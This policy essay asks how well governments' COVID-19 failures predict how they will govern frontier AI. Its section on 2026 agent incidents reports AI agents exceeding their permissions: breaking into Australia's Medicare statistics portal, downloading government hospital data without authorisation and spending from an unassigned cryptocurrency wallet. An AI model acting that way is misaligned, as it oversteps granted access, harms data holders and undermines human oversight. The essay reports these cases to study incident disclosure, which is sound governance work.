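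Naam (2026) disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the task length extrapolated from benchmarks is 33 times what models manage in OpenAI's own work and 41 times what they manage in Google's. But a 33-fold overestimate is only about five doublings, which at 131 days each would give governments an extra 22 months. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which is more reassuring because it means abilities in real work are growing more slowly than the benchmark trend implies.

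### Sudden and creeping crises

Political scientists distinguish sudden crises from those that build up slowly. A sudden crisis, such as an earthquake or a terrorist attack, has a clear beginning and goes straight to the top of the agenda. In the 2020 article *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard described what they called the creeping crisis, which threatens something a society values or depends on but develops over a long time and in many places. Smaller events foreshadow it, public attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities deal with only part of it.

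Creeping crises are awkward because governments never have to decide on any particular day. Each small event looks manageable, and governments can always make a case for waiting another year before paying for something expensive. More time doesn't help much with this problem and may make it worse.

Pandemic risk was a creeping crisis after SARS, until COVID-19 made it a sudden one. Most of the blunders that pessimists cite, such as the trouble over American hospitals' own tests, come from the sudden phase. Frontier AI in 2026 has more in common with the earlier phase, when the danger grew visibly but nobody had to act on it immediately. Chatham House offers climate change as another warning for AI. Governments have known about climate change for decades, but their commitments fall short of the problem, partly because they disagree over who is responsible and who should pay.

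A slow build-up does give institutions time to correct their mistakes. In the same 2020 discussion, Shah suggested that they might try some terrible policies, notice that they were terrible and fix them. Governments had little time for this in March 2020, when the results of a decision took two or three weeks to show up in hospitals. California, by contrast, passed a fairly light law on frontier models and was publishing proposals for a much stricter one about a year later. Revising rules this way works only if the early mistakes are survivable.

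### The agent incidents of 2026

Frontier AI governance also faces sudden crises. In 2026 several of them involved AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI set up a public disclosure page after the July hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under the new arrangement in September. By mid-October the page listed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). One agent had downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. Another had made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers never gave it.

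Most of the 19 incidents took place in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four it added in October all took place in June, and it was unaware of three of them until August or September.

The case with the best public record is Australian. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

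The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it in a daily check the following afternoon. They began verifying the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

By then about 92 days had passed since the breach, and for 83 of them nobody in the government could have acted. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that he described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that three other government systems might have been affected.

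The nine days inside the Australian government look a lot like 2020, with a warning that went unread for a day and a half and then unchecked over a weekend. But the 83 days before them have no close counterpart in a pandemic, and the difference counts against AI governance. Sick people turn up at hospitals whether or not anyone wants to report them, so a health agency has many chances to spot an outbreak. The first sign of trouble with an AI agent may be in the developer's own records, and even a fast government can't respond to a problem it hasn't heard about.

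The same concentration makes the problem easier to fix, because a government that wants earlier warning needs reports from only a handful of companies, a much smaller job than finding every infected person in a country. A 15-day deadline like California's, counted from 12 August, would have brought the news to Canberra two weeks sooner. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI itself had not yet documented the breach. To shorten that period, companies have to monitor their agents as they run. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all its training and evaluation runs of this kind.

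The disclosed cases may be a small sample. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026), citing Axios, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved unexpectedly. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. No health minister could pause the virus, whereas a developer can stop a training run or switch off an agent in its own data centre. In these cases, however, the decision belonged to the company.

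Emergencies can also arise when no agent has misbehaved. For example, AI companies reported weaknesses in cryptography to the US government, and the weaknesses became public in December 2026.

### Plans made before an emergency

Governments have done some preparation. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a four-hour tabletop exercise, in which more than 50 experts from government and industry talked through their response to an AI security incident. In January 2025 the agency published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about such incidents. Australia acted after the Medicare breach, which led to a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies. The breach also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

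The fullest attempt to work out what such plans should contain is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, which Chatham House published in March 2026. They start from the view that international agreement on AI has stalled and that only a serious crisis is likely to restart it. To find out when a crisis leads to lasting rules, they compared the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19. They concluded that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because it met four conditions at once, and that the response to COVID-19 did not meet them.

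| Condition | Financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric harm: the major powers suffer alike | Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies | The software spread at random, with severe effects on Britain's health service | Nearly every country suffered, but governments competed for vaccines and blamed each other |
| Pre-existing capacity | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre, but no international body with jurisdiction | WHO, already weakened and unable to enforce anything |
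| Epistemic clarity: people agree on the cause | Officials understood how trouble spread between banks | A known software flaw with a fairly simple fix | People disputed the origin of the virus and distrusted experts |
| Concentrated authority | Treasuries and central banks used emergency powers | The cyber centre coordinated through its technical reputation and informal contacts | Each government went its own way |

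The four conditions are plausible, but three cases are too few to test them, especially since the conditions come from those same cases. Symmetric harm is the least convincing. The harm from COVID-19 was unusually symmetric, hitting all the major powers within a few months, but they still quarrelled. It may matter more whether governments believe they are all in the same position.

Chatham House mostly judges success by whether a crisis left better institutions behind, and it accepts that people still argue over how well governments handled the financial crisis itself. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers within a day, and some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. An independent researcher stopped the attack that evening by buying a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies, so the episode counts as a domestic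 success on this measure, although the government had little to do with ending the attack.

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the same financial crisis as an example of failure, because governments had not prepared for mass mortgage defaults before 2007. His verdict is compatible with Chatham House's, because regulators let the danger build up for years, and then central banks and treasuries acted within days once banks began to fail. Governments handled the slow phase badly and the fast phase much better, which is the opposite of what anyone relying on extra time for AI would hope.

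An AI emergency in 2026 would meet the four conditions only in part. An incident like the Medicare breach harms one country at a time, and the United States and China might each see an advantage in the other's trouble. The cause could be easier to establish than it has been for COVID-19. Scientists still argue about where the virus came from, while OpenAI could reconstruct what its agents had done and, in some cases, the reasoning they had written down. But outsiders can use those records only if the company shares them. Capacity and authority are weaker points. Several countries have AI safety institutes with technical staff, but most of these bodies test and advise, and they lack the emergency powers that central banks had in 2008.

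Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments give safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, with the funding to carry it out and trigger conditions defined in advance. Banking already has similar triggers. Regulators score the largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. Wilkinson and colleagues also call for ways to shut down a model quickly, and for direct lines between governments like the one Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

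Wilkinson and colleagues' most useful proposal for slow institutions is to draft agreements before anyone is ready to sign them. American officials had a full text for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before countries agreed to it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Drafting early moves the slow work to a time when delay does little harm. Keeping a draft current is harder for AI, because at METR's faster rate a draft that waits two years would describe models with about a fiftieth of the time horizon of those in use. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest writing such agreements in separate parts, so that governments can settle the obligations early and adapt the details to the crisis that occurs.

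## The kinds of competence each task demands

Extra time to prepare helps only a government that can do the work, an ability political scientists call state capacity. In *State Capacity*, Brink Lindsey (2021) of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes it as the ability to raise taxes, keep order and provide public goods effectively. He counts COVID-19 as the latest in a run of American failures that includes the Iraq War, Hurricane Katrina and the financial crisis. But occupying Iraq, rescuing people from a flooded city and supervising banks take different skills. The pandemic is good evidence about AI only if AI governance needs the skills that failed in 2020.

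### Four capacities and four kinds of agency

Martin Lodge and Kai Wegrich, who study public administration, distinguish four capacities in Risk & Regulation's *Advancing governance innovation*:

- *Delivery* is making things happen at the front line. Hertie School's *The Governance Report 2014* uses rubbish collection and water supply as examples.
- *Regulation* is monitoring, inspecting and enforcing, as a telecommunications regulator does.
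- *Coordination* is bringing together organisations that each hold part of the authority over a problem.
- *Analysis* is interpreting information and forecasting what may happen.

Delivery capacity is much the same as operational competence, the ability to produce something at scale and on time. Lodge and Wegrich think every policy area needs all four capacities, even if a government hires companies or charities for some of the work. One of their examples is a friendly letter that nudges people to pay their tax early. Somebody has to work out what persuades taxpayers, print and send the letters, and get several ministries to cooperate, even though the policy looks almost free.

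The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can see what their staff do and whether anyone can see the results. The examples below come from *For Whom the Bureaucracy Toils*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of his book *Bureaucracy*.

| | Results are easy to see | Results are hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is easy to see** | Production: the Social Security Administration | Procedural: the Occupational Safety and Health Administration |
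| **Work is hard to see** | Craft: the Army Corps of Engineers | Coping: police departments |

A manager at Social Security can check that a clerk processed a claim and that the right payment went out. A manager of workplace-safety inspectors can count their visits, but can't easily tell how many accidents the visits prevented. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, explained that agencies whose results are hard to measure tend to measure their activities instead. Crime rises and falls for many reasons besides policing, so police departments track response times and arrests, which may have little to do with how safe the streets are.

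### The CDC's first test kits

The faulty American test kits of February 2020 look like a plain failure of delivery. The virus's genome became public on 12 January, and the CDC began work on a test within days. Such tests copy short stretches of the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. Short pieces of DNA called primers mark the stretch to copy, and another piece, the probe, gives off light during copying. The CDC's kit tested for three stretches, N1, N2 and N3, so that it would still work if the virus mutated. One CDC laboratory made the primers and probes, another mixed and checked them in bulk, and a third filled the vials and packed the kits.

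The CDC started sending kits to state laboratories on 5 February. Within days, several laboratories reported that N3, and to a lesser extent N1, gave a positive signal when no virus was present. The CDC's own scientists investigated and found two unrelated faults (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*). Synthetic DNA had contaminated the N1 material while it was in a research laboratory for quality checks. They identified the DNA because it differed from the real virus at four points and matched a sequence that the CDC had made at about the same time. The N3 fault was in the design, because the probe and one of the primers could stick to each other and produce a signal without any virus. When the scientists ran N3 from a distributed kit on plain water, 97% of the reactions gave a false signal, compared with 0.5–2% for two other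 batches.

According to NPR's *CDC Report* (2020), a final quality check on 6 February suggested that the CDC's test kit could fail 33% of the time, but the CDC did not recall the kits. An internal review that NPR obtained found that staff had used the wrong quality-control protocols.

The health department investigated the test kit failure more than once. Two of its lawyers interviewed nine CDC employees and contractors for HHS Office of the General Counsel's *Summary of the Findings* (2020). A later audit, HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), looked for organisational causes. The lead laboratory had no written procedures for developing a test kit. It had very little staff and space because the CDC had no established process for providing them, and a gap in oversight of its work developed as the response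 grew. The auditors wrote that these weaknesses "may have contributed" to the failure, which is more cautious than their title. They noted that the CDC had a working kit by late February, less than two months after the genome was published.

Scale became the problem after these failures, which occurred when mass production had hardly begun. Lindsey (2022), in *Incapacitated*, argues that only the big private laboratories could have tested enough people, and that the CDC was used to working alone or with a small network of public laboratories. The same habit had left the agency short of tests during the Zika outbreak of 2015–16. The FDA's control over test approvals added to the delay.

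Even plentiful tests might not have been enough. In *Comprehensive review of how U.S. handled pandemic lays out lessons learned*, Philip Zelikow, who led the Covid Crisis Group, told Brangham and Norris that even with ten million tests already in warehouses, officials would have had no strategy for using them. They could have used the tests to track the disease, protect nursing homes or reopen schools, and each of these needs a different number of tests in different places.

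### Late lockdowns in Britain

In the spring of 2020, Britain failed at analysis and at turning analysis into decisions. Baroness Heather Hallett's public inquiry heard 166 witnesses on the subject. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) gives her verdict of "too little, too late" on all four of the country's governments.

Early on, the health department gave misleading assurances about its readiness, and people in government widely and wrongly believed that the country was well prepared. Hallett called February "a lost month" in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. Scientific advisers had learned that China had far more serious cases than it was reporting, and that the virus had spread beyond China. Ministers knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. It also became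 clear that the test-and-trace system could not cope with a pandemic. Yet the governments did not speed up their response. On 16 March the UK government advised people to keep their distance from others and to isolate if ill, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home.

Hallett found that by then ministers had no choice but to lock down, but only because of what they had failed to do earlier. Modelling suggests that a lockdown one week sooner would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Because that earlier lockdown never happened, the reduction in deaths is more certain than its size. Hallett also thought that if the milder restrictions had come earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. The complaints that governments acted too late and that they did too much are partly compatible, because the delay helped to make drastic measures unavoidable.

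Hallett found that the government never gave the expert group SAGE clear objectives, though she praised the group for high-quality advice at extreme pace. Bad science was not the main cause of the failures in the pandemic response. SAGE could estimate how a measure would affect infections, but it could not decide for ministers how many infections or closed schools to accept. Ministers also kept saying they were "following the science", which gave the false impression that the scientists were making the decisions.

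The second wave is stronger evidence, because ignorance no longer explains much of the failure. By autumn 2020 Britain had better data and more testing, and experts had been predicting a second wave since early in the pandemic. The UK government still did not impose a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October, and England went into a longer lockdown on 5 November. Hallett called the repeated failings inexcusable. In December Britain became the first country to begin a vaccination programme. Within a few months, the government had been very good at delivery but bad at acting on a forecast.

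### Divided authority and the advice on masks

No federal commission ever investigated the American response. The nearest equivalent is the Covid Crisis Group's book *Lessons from the Covid War*, which draws on sessions with 274 people involved in the response, according to American Scientist's *The COVID Commission That Never Was* (2024). Much of what they described was a failure of coordination. The United States has nearly 3,000 state and local public health agencies, by Lindsey's count, and their exchange of data with the CDC was patchy. Hospitals kept excellent electronic records but often did not share them, even with other hospitals in the same city, so officials could not see where the virus was spreading. In early March, most members of the White House task force had never worked together under pressure. By May, Lindsey writes, President Trump had essentially given up any federal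 role in testing, tracing and isolation. This left state and local officials with closures, which they could impose without knowing who was infected.

Britain found it difficult to coordinate even four governments. In the early weeks Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied too much on London to lead. Later, because ministers had chosen to use public health law and not the Civil Contingencies Act, each government made its own rules, while people continued to cross the borders between them. Hallett heard that Boris Johnson and some of the other leaders did not trust each other. Northern Ireland's ministers also had trouble agreeing among themselves. In the autumn of 2020 they extended their restrictions for a week, let them lapse for a week and then brought them back for two. Cases rose by 25% during the week without restrictions.

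The advice on masks was a failure of communication, which Lodge and Wegrich do not list as a separate capacity among their four. At first, American health authorities discouraged the public from wearing masks. Lindsey says they did so because they misread the evidence on whether masks worked and wanted to save a dwindling supply for health workers. They then reversed the advice. The Covid Crisis Group lists the failures to promote masks from the outset and to have enough of them among the missed opportunities. The CDC was slower still to accept that the virus travels through the air in fine particles. It conceded the possibility in October 2020 but did not issue guidance that properly reflected it until May 2021.

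The reversal came from a mistake in analysis and a shortage of masks, which better wording would not have solved. Officials made it worse by not being frank about the shortage. Britain's "Stay at Home" slogan was simple, and people obeyed it, but it also discouraged some of them from seeking medical help when they needed it.

### Science, money and the ability to use them

The Covid Crisis Group concluded that no country went into the pandemic knowing more than the United States or spent more on it. In a passage that American Scientist quotes, the group blamed the poor US response on an "erosion of operational capabilities in much of American civil governance", which it thought Iraq and Afghanistan had also exposed. Zelikow, in *How America Lost the COVID-19 War*, wrote that scientific knowledge had advanced far beyond people's organised ability to apply it. The group saw the vaccine programme,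 Operation Warp Speed, as the great exception. Zelikow credited the programme mainly with buying, manufacturing and distributing vaccines, and much less with research.

Lindsey reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. He considers three explanations for the American death toll: poor political leadership, a divided political culture and a lack of state capacity. He gives most weight to the third. His evidence is largely comparative. In 2020 the United States recorded nearly 350,000 COVID-19 deaths, while Japan had fewer than 3,500 and Taiwan had seven. He argues that government agencies learn to follow procedure because they get no market feedback on their performance, and that the CDC and the FDA kept doing so in an emergency that required improvisation.

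The comparison with Europe is less clear. By Lindsey's own figures, the United States had recorded 310 deaths per 100,000 people by the end of August 2022, and Britain, which has a much more centralised health system, had recorded 305. Fragmentation alone can't explain the American death rate.

Lindsey's account also seems to conflict with the audit of the test kits. He thinks the CDC was too attached to procedure, but the HHS Office of Inspector General found a laboratory with no written procedure for the job it was doing. These can both be true if the agency's rules protected its control over testing but did little to ensure that the tests worked. The two diagnoses have different implications for AI, though. A regulator that applies written rules carefully would be badly suited to the kind of emergency Lindsey describes, but quite well suited to much of frontier AI governance.

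### Which failures carry over to AI

A testing standard for frontier models applies to a handful of companies. Writing one takes no swabs or warehouses and doesn't require millions of people to change how they live. British ministers had to write rules for a whole population, and Hallett found those rules often too complex and extremely difficult to enforce. These differences can make the failures of 2020 seem to have little bearing on AI.

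An AI regulator will rarely have to deliver anything to a whole population, though it may in an emergency like the WannaCry attack. It will also need delivery capacity in a narrower sense. In *Capacity in regulation*, Lodge and Mennicken (2017) adapt the four capacities to regulators and define delivery as the ability to organise regulatory processes. Services Australia fell short on this when it was slow to pick up OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach.

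But setting aside delivery makes governments' pandemic record worse, because it removes successes as well as failures. If a shortage of tests has little bearing on AI, so does success in manufacturing vaccines. Vaccines were the best thing governments helped to achieve in the pandemic, and Lindsey cites estimates that they saved over a million American lives in 2021 alone.

The problems with the first test kits are also more relevant to AI than they sound. A small technical team had to develop a new test in a hurry, with too few staff, no written method and unclear oversight, and the agency did not act on a bad result from its own check. The same could happen at a government centre that tests AI models, where the tests are also new and the people who can design them are scarce because AI companies want to hire them too. Lodge and Mennicken say that before a regulator's methods can work, it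 needs technical skills and enough staff, among other things. They add that regulators with similar legal powers have performed quite differently, so the powers in the EU's AI Act are not enough to predict how well its AI Office will use them.

AI testers have the harder job in one respect, because their mistakes are harder to detect. State laboratories caught the CDC's mistake within days because the test gave a positive signal on plain water. If an AI test misses a dangerous ability, nobody may notice until someone uses it. If no harm follows, it is hard to know whether the test worked or the model was harmless anyway. In Wilson's terms, a government centre that runs its own tests is a procedural agency, which can see its staff's work but not the results. Where developers test their own models in private, as California's law largely allows, the regulator can see neither and is closer to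 a police department. Its managers will be tempted to count reports received or models tested. Independent auditors would let the regulator see the work. Wilson advised police to judge results by measuring small things, such as the number of drug dealers on one street before and after a change in patrols. An AI regulator could similarly give its testers a model with a known flaw and measure how often they find it.

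The pandemic offers less evidence about regulation, the capacity that AI governance uses most. Lodge and Wegrich's example from finance is a closer comparison. Before the crisis of 2007–08, neither the banks nor their regulators understood the new financial products well. Regulators seldom questioned whether the banks were able or willing to comply, and politicians wanted a light touch. The same could happen with AI, where the companies hold most of the expertise.

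Both fields need analysis and coordination, and the comparison holds best for failures of these kinds. Britain had good advice in 2020 but no agreed objective and no plan for acting on a given forecast. American testing of frontier models has a similar gap. The federal government can learn that a model is dangerous, but the order that set up the NSA's tests gives it no authority to make developers get permission before release. An evaluation whose result doesn't commit anyone to a decision is like Zelikow's warehouse of unused tests.

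Coordination should be easier for frontier AI than for a pandemic in one way, because there are few developers and they already keep records of what their models do. But authority over them is still divided, between the states and federal bodies in America and among sector regulators in Britain. Communication could also fail again, because officials who know of a weakness that attackers might exploit have a reason not to be fully frank, as health officials did when masks were in short supply.

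| Pandemic failure | Type | AI counterpart | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty CDC test kits, February 2020 | Delivery, with weak quality control | A flawed test of a frontier model | Fairly well; the AI error would be harder to spot |
| Too few tests in the following months | Delivery at scale | Little outside an emergency | Poorly |
| Late lockdowns in Britain | Analysis and decision | Test results or forecasts with no agreed response | Well |
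| Fragmented federal and state action | Coordination | Rules and testing divided among states, federal bodies and countries | Well, though there are fewer companies to reach |
| Changing advice on masks | Communication, after errors in analysis and supply | Public warnings about a model or a security weakness | Partly |

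## Whether failure at one agency predicts failure at another

The CDC and the FDA did much of the federal work in the American pandemic response, but neither has a leading part in frontier AI governance. That work falls to Commerce Department bodies such as BIS and NIST, and increasingly to the intelligence agencies. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took charge of a new AI task force in October 2026, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The CDC's record is evidence about these bodies only if something connects them, such as shared hiring rules, budgets or political leadership, or a similar level of competence across the government.

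### How officials rate each other's agencies

Agencies do such different work that no single test can compare them all. In *Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill*, Richardson, Clinton and Lewis (2018) instead surveyed political appointees and senior career managers from August to December 2014. The 3,551 respondents, 24% of those invited, each rated the workforces of up to eight agencies from 1 (not at all skilled) to 5 (very skilled). Almost none could rate their own agency.

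Some people rate more harshly than others, so every online respondent was asked about the same two agencies, the government's budget office and its personnel office. Richardson and colleagues fitted a model in which each rating equals α + β × skill, plus random error, where α is the official's baseline and β is how widely the official spreads their ratings. The model gives extra weight to officials who often work with the agency they are rating. Ratings from 1,975 officials produced scores for 159 agencies, scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

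The table gives scores from the appendix for agencies that matter in one field or the other.

| Agency | Skill score, 2014 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 1.83 | 1.49 to 2.17 |
| CDC | 1.53 | 1.27 to 1.80 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | 1.06 | 0.52 to 1.56 |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 0.78 | 0.21 to 1.38 |
| National Nuclear Security Administration, in the Energy Department | 0.68 | −0.21 to 1.38 |
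| FDA | 0.36 | 0.07 to 0.66 |
| NIST | 0.34 | −0.51 to 1.18 |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | 0.14 | −0.27 to 0.56 |
| Department of Energy as a whole | −0.10 | −0.60 to 0.39 |
| Department of Health and Human Services as a whole | −0.33 | −0.56 to −0.10 |
| Department of Commerce as a whole | −0.57 | −0.85 to −0.29 |

Neither BIS nor the NSA has a score. NIST's score is based on only 31 ratings, compared with 104 for the CDC, so its range is very wide and it could be well above or below the FDA's.

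The health department contains both the NIH, which has the highest score of all, and the Indian Health Service, at −1.68. If two agencies in the same department can be 3.5 standard deviations apart, the quality of the CDC's staff is a poor guide to the quality of staff at NIST, which is in another department. As far as staff skill goes, the change of agencies weakens the inference from COVID-19 to AI.

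### What the CDC's reputation was worth

The CDC ranked fifth out of 159, behind the NIH, the Federal Reserve, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Just over five years later, it sent out the faulty test kits.

The failure of the CDC's test kits is a better reason to distrust the workforce ratings than to expect less of the agencies with lower ones. The CDC had one of the most respected workforces in the government. If a lack of skill caused its failure, a middling workforce at NIST or in the wider Commerce Department should do worse on AI. But the later audit pointed to missing procedures, too little space and a gap in oversight, and a survey about how skilled people are doesn't measure any of these.

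In June 2014, two months before the survey opened, the CDC disclosed that dozens of its staff might have come into contact with live anthrax because a laboratory had not properly killed its samples. The CDC kept its good reputation among senior officials even though poor laboratory procedure there was already a known problem.

The FDA shows a different weakness in the scores. The agency, rated slightly above average, delayed hospitals' own tests in February 2020 and authorised the first vaccine that December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. A single score for the agency could not have predicted both. Richardson and colleagues say they can't conclusively show that the perceptions are accurate, and they recommend the scores mainly to people who want to study perceptions.

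### A wider decline in the federal workforce

Pessimists could accept all this and still argue that something was wrong across the whole government. Lewis (2021), one of the three political scientists, argues in *Is the Failed Pandemic Response a Symptom of a Diseased Administrative State?* that the problems went well beyond public health and had built up under presidents of both parties.

His evidence is a summer 2020 survey of thousands of federal executives, who this time answered about their own agencies. Sixty per cent agreed that an inadequately skilled workforce was a significant obstacle to their agency's core mission, up from 39% in 2014. Only 45% said they had enough employees to do a quality job, compared with 58% of executives in private companies. Fifty-six per cent agreed that their organisation was investing now for future success, compared with 69% in the private sector.

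Lewis's explanation for the last gap matters most for AI. Congress funds agencies through a series of stopgaps, and political appointees usually leave before any long-term investment produces results. Slow hiring rules and uncompetitive pay for senior staff add to the problem. NIST works under much the same conditions as the CDC. Mary Hesse's test for analogies requires this kind of shared cause, so the pandemic is more informative about AI than one would conclude from the skill scores alone.

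The rise from 39% to 60% is weaker evidence than it looks, though. It comes from only two surveys, and the second took place during a pandemic that had changed the work of 59% of the respondents. Lewis acknowledges that the question also doesn't show whether respondents meant that staff were less able, that there were too few of them, or that they had the wrong skills for new work. The executives were judging their own agencies, and a manager whose agency is struggling may prefer to blame the workforce. Political feeling was also strong, with some respondents afraid of retaliation for what they wrote and others accusing the survey of bias against President Trump.

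The share of executives who said their agency could recruit the best employees rose by about ten percentage points between 2014 and 2020, as did the share who said it could retain them. Lewis suggests that a weak economy may have made government jobs more attractive. That could well be right, but the increases are hard to reconcile with the idea that skills collapsed over the same six years.

The survey also found that 70% of executives trusted their own agency's senior leaders to respond well in a crisis, but only 19% trusted the White House to. Politics surely influenced both answers, and Lewis found it difficult to separate the president's choices from the state of the bureaucracy. But moving a problem from the CDC to NIST doesn't change who is president or how the White House makes decisions. Donald Trump was president in 2020 and is again in 2026, so any weakness or strength in the White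 House carries over to AI more directly than the CDC's laboratory practice does. The strengths include those his first administration showed in launching Operation Warp Speed.

### Capacity to do what

Bednar (2023), in *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021*, used more than 190 million federal personnel records, rather than surveys, to score 261 agencies year by year. He picked out employees whose official job descriptions include making policy. Each agency's score combines five measures of these employees: how many have degrees, how long they have served, what they earn, how many there are, and their share of the agency's workforce.

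An agency whose capacity score was one standard deviation above the mean was 12% more likely to finish a pending regulation at any given moment than an agency with an average score. That advantage is modest, and most of the variation in how quickly agencies finish their rules must come from something else.

Bednar argues that an agency's capacity has to be judged against a particular task. The Federal Communications Commission manages the radio spectrum with about 1,500 people, who could not deliver 162 million pieces of mail a day as the Postal Service does. The choice of measure also matters. Officials rated the Department of Energy's workforce slightly below average in 2014, yet the department is among the top ten major agencies on Bednar's scores for making policy. Because the two best available measures give such different results for one department, neither can settle whether the agencies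 handling AI are better than those that handled the pandemic.

Bednar's method would also undervalue a new AI office, because it gives higher scores for long service and an office that hires from AI companies will have many recent arrivals. The government's public personnel data also leave out the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so the personnel scores don't cover the intelligence side of AI governance.

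Martin Williams, who studies public management at Oxford, has a more basic objection. In *Beyond State Capacity* (Williams, 2020), he accepts that the concept of state capacity is useful for comparing whole countries over long periods. But capacity is what a bureaucracy could do, and he argues that this usually differs from what it does, for two reasons.

One reason is that agencies consist of many people whose work has to fit together. Suppose, for illustration, that a job has three stages, each handled by a team that succeeds 95% of the time. If all three stages have to go right, the job succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If one team slips to 50%, the probability falls to about 45%, even though the other two are as good as before. The CDC's kit passed through three laboratories, and a high average level of skill could not protect it from a fault in one of them.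 Informal habits matter too. Two organisations with the same rules, staff and budget can perform very differently because people have learned to trust each other in only one of them.

The other reason is that agencies answer to several masters, such as a president, a legislature, courts and interest groups. These keep fighting over a policy after it is officially settled, so the agency may have to speed up, slow down or change direction several times.

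Williams's argument undermines the second premise of the case from COVID-19, that governments are generally incompetent. The premise treats competence as something a government as a whole has more or less of. If performance instead depends on how particular teams fit together and who gives them orders, the CDC's failure is weak evidence about NIST, as a success would have been. Predicting how AI agencies will perform requires looking at those agencies themselves.

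### Money, staff and turnover at the AI bodies

CAISSI, the centre within NIST that tests frontier models, is the nearest American equivalent to the CDC laboratory that developed the test. It had about $15 million for 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in May 2026 that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything in the administration's own AI Action Plan. The president requested $27 million for 2027, close to IFP's figure for a minimal version of the centre. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed in January that the centre could use more resources.

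Pay is part of the difficulty. IFP's estimate assumes that each technical employee earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, but IFP says the centre would need to pay senior researchers more to compete with AI companies.

CAISI's leadership has been even less stable than its funding. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has been filling in since then (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to a report in The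 Information cited by Reuters (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

The centre's staff could still be strong. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, describes them as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The CDC had a similar reputation in 2014, so the reputation is little assurance by itself. The centre lacks influence. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI's staff seem to have tested the technology only days beforehand, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But by Transformer's account, the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the tests made little difference. Williams describes a similar situation, in which an able office has several masters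 who disagree.

In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised the reports with two White House officials that month. Outside experts can't find mistakes in assessments they never see, so secrecy removes the kind of check that exposed the CDC's faulty kits.

People disagree about whether moving the centre closer to the White House will help. Critics told ABC News that officials might soften or bury findings to please the industry, while others expected the move to bring more prominence and money. Bednar's data give the critics some support, because agencies with more legal independence from the president tend to score higher on capacity. Earlier research using the 2014 ratings found no such difference.

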